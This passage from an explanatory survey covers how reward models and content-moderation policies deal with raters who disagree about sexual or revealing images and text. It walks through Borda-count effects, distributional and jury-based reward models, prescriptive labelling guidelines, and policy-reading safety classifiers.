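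They proved that, with hidden context, ordinary Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another output, averaged over all other outputs. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give each output any score.

Suppose the choices are the swimwear photograph, a good portrait and a blurry portrait. The 60% rank them in that order. The other 40% put the good portrait first, the blurry one second and the swimwear photograph last.

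| Image | Preferred to swimwear | Preferred to good portrait | Preferred to blurry portrait | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimwear photograph | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Good portrait | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blurry portrait | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The swimwear photograph wins both of its comparisons, but the good portrait gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count. The fitted reward model would predict that only 42% of raters prefer the swimwear photograph to the good portrait. If the developer removed the blurry portrait from the data, the swimwear photograph would get the higher score. A revealing picture's score can therefore depend on which other pictures are in the dataset.

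The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misstate their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer the blurry portrait to the good one, the good portrait's count would fall to 40% and the swimwear photograph would win. Paid raters have little reason to coordinate like this, but users of an open website might do so.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from richer families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The few students who need them lose far more than the others gain. The researchers prove that no method based only on such comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even if it predicts a spread of opinion.

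To test whether their models could detect hidden context, they used chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and hid which criterion each rater had used. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text could explain. For the mean-and-variance model, this was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical model showed the same pattern.

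They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, a reward model scored one safe reply and one harmful one. The "cautious" versions in the table used the score at the bottom 1% of the predicted spread instead of its average.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
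| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread did not help on its own. When average scores were used, both new models scored the harmful reply higher more often than the ordinary model did, so the benefit came from the cautious rule. The disagreement in this test also came from two sets of instructions rather than from people with different standards. Something similar could happen with sexual images if some raters judged attractiveness and others judged whether a picture was fit to publish.

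### Detecting real disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested distributional reward models on the chatbot datasets where ordinary ones had failed to detect split votes. They changed the mean-and-variance method to learn from ties and from how strongly each rater preferred a reply, as well as from which reply won, and to account for people's tendency to like similar replies. They also trained a categorical model on HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5.

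In the table, "detection" is the chance that a model ranks a strongly divided pair as more divided than a pair on which raters agreed, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, 2023 method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
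| Mean-and-variance, new method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Categorical | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model detected more disagreement than the Bradley–Terry model without losing accuracy. But even at the best detection score, the model gets the order wrong about 35% of the time. It may be good enough to decide which images or replies should go to more raters, but it is too unreliable to replace the raters.

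The categorical model's measure of disagreement also misses splits between less extreme ratings. It multiplies the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5, so the swimwear photograph, with its 2s and 4s, would count as causing no disagreement.

As a practical test, the researchers used the categorical model to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark. They read the top 50 and found that 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse. They did not compare these with 50 randomly chosen prompts, so it is hard to tell how much the model helped.

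### Why the 2026 variance-aware model needs anchors

The scores from a mean-and-variance model trained only on comparisons have no fixed scale or zero point. If every average and every width doubles, the predicted votes stay the same, because the gap between two images' averages and their combined width both double. Adding 10 to every average also leaves the predicted votes unchanged. A developer therefore couldn't set a fixed rule such as "block anything below 2".

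Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this with two extra labels for each reply, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 2.5 and 3.5. Among the generally uncertain raters in the first table, 76% gave the swimwear photograph at least a 3 and 40% gave it at least a 4. On a standard bell curve, those shares correspond to 0.71 and −0.25, so:

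width = (3.5 − 2.5) / (0.71 + 0.25) ≈ 1.04

average = 2.5 + 1.04 × 0.71 ≈ 3.24

These are close to the true values of 0.98 and 3.2. Anchors can set the scale of a bell curve, but the method fails with two opposed camps, whose opinions don't fit one. The same 60% are above both thresholds, so the formula divides by zero.

The widths could still be useful despite the scale problem, because doubling every number wouldn't change which image has the wider spread. But Fang and colleagues found that without anchors, the predicted width was strongly correlated with the predicted average and so added little information, though anchors weakened this correlation.

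The anchor labels came from other AI models because the datasets had no such labels from people. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a reward model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. This gain is hard to interpret because some of it could come from copying a stronger model's judgments. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.2%. For sexual images, a developer could instead ask human raters two questions about acceptability, such as whether a picture is tolerable and whether it is entirely fine.

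### Separate peaks in repeated ratings

*Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) compares predicted spreads with HelpSteer2's repeated human ratings. For helpfulness, 24% of replies received both low and high scores.

The researchers measured how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn the predicted spread into the human one. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points with the diffusion model and 1.03 with a fixed spread used for every reply. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02. But on two other measures, the fixed spread matched the correctness ratings slightly better than the diffusion model did.

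The diffusion model's helpfulness scores formed separate peaks for 38% of replies on which raters differed by at most one point, 56% of those on which they differed by two or more, and 63% of those to which they gave both low and high scores. Peaks were more common when raters disagreed more, but there were many false alarms. Raters differed by two or more points on about 43% of all replies. If these figures describe the same replies, that share rises only to about 53% among replies with separate peaks.

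The comparison also leaves out the most relevant alternatives, simpler models that predict a different spread for each reply, such as categorical or mean-and-variance models. The results show that the diffusion model adapts to individual replies, but not that it is better than these models.

The spreads had some practical use. Discarding the most uncertain 30% of decisions raised accuracy on a harmlessness test from 74.0% to 78.5%. When the model had to decide every case, subtracting 0.4 times the spread's width from the average raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

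### Choosing a jury

A predicted spread describes whoever supplied the ratings. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a developer change that after collecting the data:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater in the dataset would score a new item, using the text, the rater's past answers and the rater's demographic groups.
2. The developer describes a jury, such as six men and six women.
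3. The software draws 12 matching raters, predicts their answers and combines them.
4. It repeats this with many other juries that fit the description and returns the middle result.

Suppose 80% of men and 40% of women accept the swimwear photograph. About 60% of a jury of six men and six women would accept it, but only about 47% of a jury of two men and ten women would, so the verdict would change. The differences between men and women in DIVE were much smaller. If 65% of men and 55% of women accepted the photograph, even an all-female jury would usually accept it.

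Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five raters from a pool of 17,280. On new comments, an ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.90 points. A version that knew only each rater's groups was off by 0.81, and the full version by 0.61. Most of the improvement came from knowing the individual rater rather than the rater's gender, race or politics.

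The full version's error also varied less across groups. The ordinary classifier's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for jury learning.

The researchers also asked 18 content moderators to design juries, and analyzed 16 of the juries. These included 2.9 times as many non-White people as the original rater pool, and their verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 14% of comments. The 14% reflects both the juries' different members and their different prediction method.

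A jury doesn't necessarily protect the minority. If raters split 60% to 40% in favor of accepting the photograph, a representative jury that decides by majority vote will still accept it. The developer can see the predicted dissent and who it comes from, but it affects the result only if the developer acts on it.

### Raising the lowest group's score

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, build protection for minorities into the training objective. They first sort the preference data into clusters with similar tastes and train a reward model for each. The method alternates between assigning data to clusters and updating the reward models. They then train the chatbot to maximize the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

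objective = lowest group's average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

One group gives the swimwear photograph a 4 and the other gives it a 2, while both give the plain portrait a 3. Averaging over all raters favors the swimwear photograph, 3.2 to 3, but this objective favors the portrait because its lowest group score is 3 rather than 2. The groups' sizes don't affect this result, so the portrait would still win if only 2% of raters objected to the photograph, as long as the method identified them as a separate group.

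The method also has to compare scores between groups, but the zero point of each group's scores is arbitrary. If a developer added 100 to all of one group's scores, that group would never be the worst off. The developer therefore has to put the groups on a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine the outcome.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model can't adequately represent sufficiently diverse preferences. They report that their method worked on two language models, GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that this work, like several other attempts to represent diverse preferences, relied on simulated disagreements. *MPO* (2025), which proposes another way to combine preferences, says Chakraborty and colleagues' method has notable practical limitations.

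### Predicting one person

Personalized reward models predict each person's judgments separately instead of combining them. The clearest evidence for this approach comes from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 100 Americans rated how harmful it would be, from 0 to 100, for an AI system to answer each of 150 requests, most of them borderline. Everyone rated all 150, so the researchers could use 100 of each person's ratings as examples and test predictions on the other 50.

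| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 38.6 points |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 26.3 points |
| GPT-4.1, examples with average ratings | 25.4 points |
| GPT-4.1, written profile of the person's values | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4.1, examples with the person's own ratings | 19.6 points |

Using a person's own ratings instead of average ratings reduced the error by about 23%. Some of this gain could come from learning how high or low each person tends to score, rather than which requests they object to. An error of almost 20 points is still large for a method that needs 100 ratings from each user. GPT-5 did no better, with an error of 19.5 points.

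Demographic and psychological traits were much less informative. On their own, they explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%, partly because the requests ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so ratings varied more between requests than between people. But together with the jury results, this is good evidence against using someone's demographic group in place of their answers.

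Predicting one user well, as *Personalize at Test Time* tried to do for PickScore's most active users, suits a private image generator, but it doesn't settle what a social network should show everyone. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that predicting one user well isn't evidence that a system represents a population's disagreements.

### A spread still needs a decision rule

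A system that has to choose between the swimwear photograph and the plain portrait can show only one of them. The same ratings support either choice:

| Rule | Swimwear photograph | Plain portrait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote between them | 60% | 40% | Swimwear |
| Average score | 3.2 | 3 | Swimwear |
| Average minus 0.4 widths | 2.8 | 3 | Portrait |
| Score at the bottom 1% | 2 | 3 | Portrait |
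| Lowest group's average | 2 | 3 | Portrait |
| One user's predicted score | 4 or 2 | 3 | Depends on the user |

The cautious rules also differ. If only 2% of raters gave the swimwear photograph a 2 and the rest gave it a 4, subtracting 0.4 widths would leave it at about 3.8, well ahead of the portrait. The bottom-1% rule would still choose the portrait, in effect giving the 2% a veto. A veto seems reasonable for something that could seriously harm a few people, but is harder to defend for a holiday photograph that a few find distasteful.

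Giving every group equal weight isn't neutral either. As Wu and Bodhwani explain, splitting one viewpoint into two groups increases its influence even if nobody changes their mind. A developer who divided religious raters by denomination but kept secular raters together would give religious views more weight.

A predicted spread is still useful despite these objections. With only a single score of 3.2, the developer couldn't apply most of these rules or see that they lead to different choices.

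### Small groups and private attitudes

Choosing a panel requires good estimates for each group on it. If 60% of a group would accept an image, an estimate from six of its members will typically be off by 20 percentage points, compared with 5 points for an estimate from 100 members. Defining groups more narrowly can make the estimates worse because each group has fewer members.

Models can reduce this noise by borrowing information from similar raters. Gordon and colleagues caution that borrowing too much can erase a small group's distinctive views. An accurate overall prediction can hide such errors. In the jury example, a model could reverse the sexes, predicting that 40% of men and 80% of women would accept the photograph, and still get the overall 60% right.

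Predicting individuals' ratings also requires a record of each person's answers. For sexual content, that record could show what someone finds offensive or appealing, alongside personal details. Li and colleagues asked raters about their sexual orientation, religion and politics, and released the data without names. They acknowledge that their findings could be misused to profile or stereotype people. The jury learning interface shows developers each juror's background and past ratings. Removing names may not be enough to protect people in small groups. For example, the jury learning study's test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men.

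The methods differ in how much of this information they need. A company can train a categorical model on the number of raters who gave each score, then delete the individual records. Jury learning requires a record of which answers came from the same person. A personalized system could avoid a hidden profile by letting users choose how much nudity they want to see, although a simple setting would miss finer distinctions.

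### Evidence on sexual content

None of these studies reports how well a distributional reward model, jury learning or MaxMin-RLHF works on sexual content. The distributional models were trained on chatbot replies, and the jury learning model on toxic comments. The personalized models for PickScore's users were trained on images of every kind.

*PLURIHARMS* includes requests related to sexual content but doesn't give a separate prediction error for them. Li and colleagues found that raters who put more weight on authority and power, and less on benevolence and equal concern for everyone, reacted more strongly to sexual content. The effect was small, and they examined many other combinations of traits and topics.

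DIVE's 300 explicit images would allow a more direct test. They are too few to train a large model, but each has about 32 ratings, far more than the three to five in the test of the diffusion model. Researchers could train several kinds of distributional model on other images and check which best predicts the spread of harm scores for these 300. With that many ratings per image, they could also check whether sexual images divide people into opposed groups often enough for separate peaks to matter.

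## Written rules in place of votes

A developer who predicts people's opinions still has to decide which opinions count. Many companies decide this at the start by writing a policy, training raters to apply it, and treating any departure from it as an error.

The best argument for a written policy is that it treats similar pictures alike. If a swimwear photograph splits people 60% to 40%, two random panels of five deciding by majority vote would reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time. If the company instead adopted a rule allowing swimwear in any pose, and 97% of its trained raters applied it correctly, two panels would disagree about once in 2,000 cases. The photographer could also read the rule before posting, and appeal if the company misapplied it.

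A policy can also protect people from the majority. Even if most viewers found a photograph of a breast examination racy, a company could exempt medical images. The policy stays the same when the company hires raters in another country, but votes could change. Turkish and Italian participants in the Instagram survey, for example, rated the same clothes about 1.5 points apart.

### Prescriptive and descriptive labels

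*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labeling, in which raters say what they think, from prescriptive labeling, in which they apply one view set out in guidelines. DIVE's 637 raters gave descriptive labels, and its policy raters gave prescriptive ones. When people disagree about a prescriptive label, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can try to fix either problem.

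Röttger and colleagues think the better approach depends on the purpose, since a researcher who studies attitudes needs descriptive labels and a company that enforces a policy needs prescriptive ones. They object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the resulting labels neither measure opinion properly nor follow a consistent standard.

To illustrate the difference, they asked 60 people to label 200 tweets as hateful or not. Each group of 20 got different instructions:

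| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help. Raters who received it tended to disagree about the same posts as raters who gave personal opinions, so they were probably relying on their own views. A company that gives its raters a one-sentence definition of "suggestive" may be collecting their personal opinions without realizing it.

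The detailed guidelines made a large difference, which the rarity of the labels doesn't explain. The figures imply that the more common answer made up about 83% of labels with detailed guidelines and 80% in the other two groups, so chance agreement was similar.

But the experiment measured only consistency, which doesn't show that the rules were good, since raters told to flag every tweet with an even number of words would also agree almost perfectly. The experiment also used tweets about hate speech, and suggestiveness may be harder to define in writing.

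Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that no set of guidelines covers every case. Raters have to use their own judgment on the rest, and the finished labels usually don't show where they did. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters in most prescriptive projects don't record which guideline they relied on for each item. If they did, a developer could see when two raters blocked the same photograph for different reasons, such as nudity and pose.

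### OpenAI's 2022 moderation filter

OpenAI's text filter was a prescriptive project. Apart from material involving minors, its taxonomy had three levels of sexual content:

- **S0:** non-erotic or contextualized content, such as medical or sex-education material. OpenAI did not count this as undesired.
- **S1:** erotic content that depicts nothing illegal. OpenAI counted it as undesired.
- **S2:** certain sexual activities that could be illegal in real life, judged mainly by US law. OpenAI counted this as undesired too.

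The explicit love scene from the chatbot example would be S1. The version that fades out at the bedroom door is harder to classify. OpenAI's definition of sexual content includes implicit sexual behavior, but a rater might consider the scene non-erotic, which would make it S0. Two careful raters could therefore disagree even when using the same definitions.

OpenAI dealt with such cases in regular calibration sessions, where staff reviewed ambiguous examples and cases where outside raters disagreed with the company's own auditors. Staff then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. Markov and colleagues also report that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement. OpenAI measured the quality of raters' work by treating the auditors' labels as correct.

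The company also looked for mistakes in the finished data. It split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to check the labels in the other half. Staff then audited a sample of the labels that differed from the model's predictions. If more than 30% of the sample was wrong, raters relabeled all the items where the label and prediction differed.

This is a sensible way to find careless labels, but it would also catch raters who consistently read the policy in an unusual way. OpenAI wanted that, since it was enforcing a policy. Markov and colleagues still say that the boundaries between their categories are inherently subjective, and that some text they labeled undesired might be acceptable in fiction.

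The filter also dropped the distinction between S1 and S2, which raters had been told to make. It gave one score for sexual content in general and another for material involving minors, so a developer couldn't allow S1 but block S2 using the scores alone.

### A dress code judged in two ways

People apply the same rule more or less strictly depending on how the question is worded. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an invented dress code for an office or school. An outfit broke the code if it showed a lot of skin, included short shorts or a short skirt, or had text, graphics or images on it.

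They collected 2,000 photographs of people in various outfits, blurred the faces, and recruited participants on MTurk. Twenty people judged each photograph in each of these conditions:

- **Features only:** Participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the dress code. The researchers counted a violation if a participant answered yes to any of the three.
- **Rule:** Participants read the dress code and said whether the outfit broke it. They then marked which features justified their answer.

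The features-only condition produced more violations than the other condition, by a little under 8 percentage points on average, although in theory the two should give the same result. That difference is enough to reverse some majority votes. For example, if 46% of participants thought a skirt broke the dress code, the figure based on feature labels might be 54%.

The difference was mostly in one direction, which is better evidence than its average size. The average gap, ignoring direction, was about 10 points, but two random groups of 20 people would differ by about 12 points, on average, over a photograph that splits opinion evenly.

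Part of the difference could come from asking three questions. If participants wrongly said yes to each feature 5% of the time, about 14% would report at least one feature in an outfit that had none. But this can't explain the whole difference, because participants also reported most individual features less often when they were judging a rule. This was true of 11 of the 12 features in Balagopalan and colleagues' four experiments, which covered outfits, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments.

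Another possible explanation is that people who read the dress code were picturing an office, where the same skirt might seem shorter or longer than at a party. To test this, the researchers told a third group that the clothes were for an office or school, but didn't show them the rule. The gap between describing features and judging violations remained. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether they broke a rule. Wrongly accusing someone might harm them in a way that misdescribing their skirt does not.

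### Harsher models and the missing feature

The researchers then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new photographs, using the judgments of people who had read the rule as the correct answers. In all four experiments, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and flagged more false violations. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from adding 20% to 40% random errors to the labels, or from removing 50% to 95% of the data used for training and validation.

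These models learned from every participant's answer, so majority voting didn't cause the problem. A developer could keep every rater's answer, predict their disagreement perfectly, and still get a filter harsher than people would want, because the raters answered a different question.

A platform that uses the narrow labels sold by Hive and Amazon to automatically block every miniskirt will probably block some photographs that its own raters would have allowed if they had read the rule. The platform could check this by having people judge a few hundred photographs against its policy.

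The more lenient judgments may not be correct. Under the dress code, any one of the features is a violation, so a strict manager could argue that people who let a short skirt pass were misapplying the code. People might also be more lenient toward some women than others, since men in the lingerie experiments judged Black and White women in similar clothes differently. Balagopalan and colleagues consider it an open question whether people should establish the facts first or reach a judgment and then justify it.

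The researchers left "sexually provocative" out of the dress code. They wanted features that a model might plausibly learn to recognize, so they avoided any that depended on a person's intent or required special knowledge. The experiment therefore covers visible skin and short clothes but not suggestiveness, where the gap might be larger because there is more room for doubt.

### Finding the rule a rater applied

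Raters who read the same policy can apply different versions of it without knowing. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, propose a way to find these differences from the labels alone. They build a small "annotator policy model" for each rater:

1. A language model lists concepts that could matter for safety, such as "ammunition".
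2. Software records which concepts are present in each text.
3. A simple model finds a combination of concepts that predicts the rater's labels.
4. The researchers compare the combinations for different raters.

Suppose two raters label 300 photographs as sexual or not. One rater's labels fit the rule "bikini", and the other's fit "bikini and bed". From these rules, the developer would learn that the policy doesn't say whether the setting matters, and could add a sentence about it. An agreement coefficient would show only that the two raters disagreed.

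Oesterling and colleagues examined labels from 123 people on each of 350 chatbot conversations, looking for misunderstandings of the task, ambiguous guidelines and differences in values. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some labeled a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Clearer instructions should fix that misunderstanding.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts whose labels served as the standard had accepted these responses. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to unclear guidelines, which did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough.

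But they also point out that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. A developer who adds "swimwear is acceptable on a beach but not on a bed" has made the guideline clearer and also taken a side. In the next round of labels, raters who disagree with that rule will appear to be making errors.

The method is still fairly rough. In tests on language models acting as raters, the small models predicted 71% to 83% of the labels correctly. One version, using simple either-or rules, found 47% to 78% of the items a rater had called unsafe. A rule can also fit someone's labels without being the reason for them. The researchers checked this by removing the supposed reason from texts and seeing whether the label changed, but only with language models.

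Sexual content would need extra care because so many policies on it have exceptions. In these models, a concept can count only as evidence that something is unsafe, so the rule "nudity, unless the image is medical" would need a separate concept such as "non-medical setting". Oesterling and colleagues used general safety data, so they didn't test this.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Developers usually train a classifier on thousands of labeled examples, from which it infers the policy. If the policy changes, they need new labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a written policy and the text to be checked as input, then return a decision with their reasoning. To start allowing love scenes in a fiction forum, a developer would only have to edit the policy.

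People's judgments still matter because OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts. The tool may therefore have learned how those experts read words such as "erotic" or "gratuitous", and a developer who supplies a new policy could get decisions that reflect OpenAI's reading of it.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 120b model matched the correct labels for every supplied policy on 46.3% of test items, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. This measure is strict because one mistake makes the whole item wrong. With five policies, an accuracy of 86% on each would give about the same result. On the test data from the 2022 moderation paper, both open models had an F1 score of 82.9%. OpenAI says that a classifier trained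 on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested newer models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose labels include "porn", "sexual" and "nudity". The researchers first labeled the posts themselves, then gave the models either short definitions of the labels or longer versions of the policy with its reasons, detailed rules and exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so for several labels, including those for sexual content, the researchers used definitions from Hive, which supplies Bluesky's automatic labels.

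Detailed rules roughly halved the share of ordinary posts that the models flagged, and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 on a random sample of 1,000 posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only about 27 of those posts broke the rules, so the exact scores are uncertain. But detailed rules helped every model, much as they helped Röttger and colleagues' raters.

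A model trained to enforce one policy was hard to adapt to another. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had an F1 of 0.14 with its own rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's rules.

Even with the full policy, two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, sometimes disagreed about adult content. Qwen often chose "porn" where Gemma chose "sexual" or "figurative", and each cited the rules for its own label. Two of the researchers then judged which model was right in each disagreement, across all kinds of content. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.27, compared with 0.81 when the team first labeled posts as safe or unsafe.

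The sexual posts were clearer than that low figure suggests. The researchers preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases where it chose "sexual" and Qwen chose "porn", but in only 62% of cases where Gemma chose "figurative". People can apparently agree that a post is unsafe, and often that it isn't pornographic, but have more trouble agreeing when the sexual content is figurative.

A company can also show a model what it wants through examples of past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues tried this with Bluesky's decisions. Gemini 3.5 did about as well with typical examples as with written rules, but using the examples cost nearly three times as much. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that finds similar past cases and takes a vote among their labels. A company changes its policy by relabeling the cases. The outcome again depends on a vote, but among precedents instead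 of raters, and someone still has to decide how to label the precedents.

### Written principles in training

Developers can also use written principles to train a chatbot. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, just as it would on human votes. OpenAI has gone further with deliberative alignment, in which its main reasoning models learn the safety policies directly and reason about how to apply them.

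Replacing votes with a written principle changes what a reward model's score means. When every vote was counted, the love scene that fades out had a lead of about 0.41. If the developer writes a principle against explicit scenes and the language model applies it 97% of the time, the lead rises to ln(0.97/0.03) ≈ 3.5. The reward model may be perfectly calibrated to the language model's choices, but its confidence reflects how clear the principle is rather than how many people agree with it.

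Language models don't always agree with each other either. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, without detailed guidelines. Any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses.

A rule can also leave out what matters most. If a developer penalizes an image generator for visible skin, the generator could learn to produce more provocative poses, which the rule doesn't cover. Most policies only separate acceptable content from unacceptable content, so the developer still needs people's preferences to determine which of two acceptable pictures is better. If those people even slightly prefer revealing clothes, a generator trained on their preferences could produce pictures as revealing as the policy allows.

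### OpenAI's rules on erotica

A company can reverse a label without anyone changing their opinion of the content. In 2022, OpenAI counted all erotic text as undesired. In February 2025, it relaxed its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Fortune (2025) reports that the new version permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the new version classed erotica as "sensitive", and the only sexual content it prohibited outright was material involving minors.

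An explicit scene in a novel could therefore change from a violation to an acceptable answer, and a reward model trained on the old labels would penalize it. The phrase "appropriate contexts" also leaves much open to interpretation. Raters might agree that a romance novel qualifies but disagree about a request for a "short story" with no plot.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior, but ChatGPT can be more restrictive in practice. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an "adult mode" in October 2025. OpenAI delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected. According to Android Authority, the company wants to study the effects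 of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotic content still applied.

### Who writes the rule

The main objection to written rules is that they move the disagreement to whoever writes them, as the dispute over adult mode illustrates. OpenAI's staff, advisers and investors are a much narrower group than its users, and nobody published a count of how many were on each side. Once a company has settled such a dispute, its trained raters may agree closely, but this is evidence that they were trained well, not that the public supports the rule.

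Röttger and colleagues share this concern, warning that choosing one view for the guidelines can disregard minority views if the people who hold them have no part in the process. But they also see an advantage in writing the view down, because people can then examine and challenge it. For example, anyone who reads ImageReward's instructions can object to a rule about bare breasts that refers to Chinese culture. PickScore's users may have had equally particular tastes, but these were not written down as rules that people could challenge.

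Some rules try to avoid the problem by referring back to public opinion. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court set out a three-part test for obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. A work is obscene only if all three of these are true:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex.
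- It shows sexual conduct, as defined by state law, in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Court did not require a single national standard, so a jury in one state could find a film obscene when a jury in another would not. A platform's ban on pictures "the average user would find suggestive" would be a similar rule. Raters would have to estimate what other people think, and the company would still have to define which users it meant and survey enough of them to check the estimates. In DIVE, raters usually gave higher scores when guessing how much something would offend others than when rating it for themselves, so the platform's raters could easily be too strict.

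A developer can use both descriptive ratings and policy-based labels. Descriptive ratings from a varied group can show where people disagree before anyone writes the policy, and policy raters can then apply it consistently. If the developer keeps collecting some descriptive ratings afterward, it can see how many people disagree with the policy's decisions. For example, a school website may be right to block a swimwear photograph that 40% of viewers find acceptable, but the developer couldn't learn that figure from the policy raters' labels alone.
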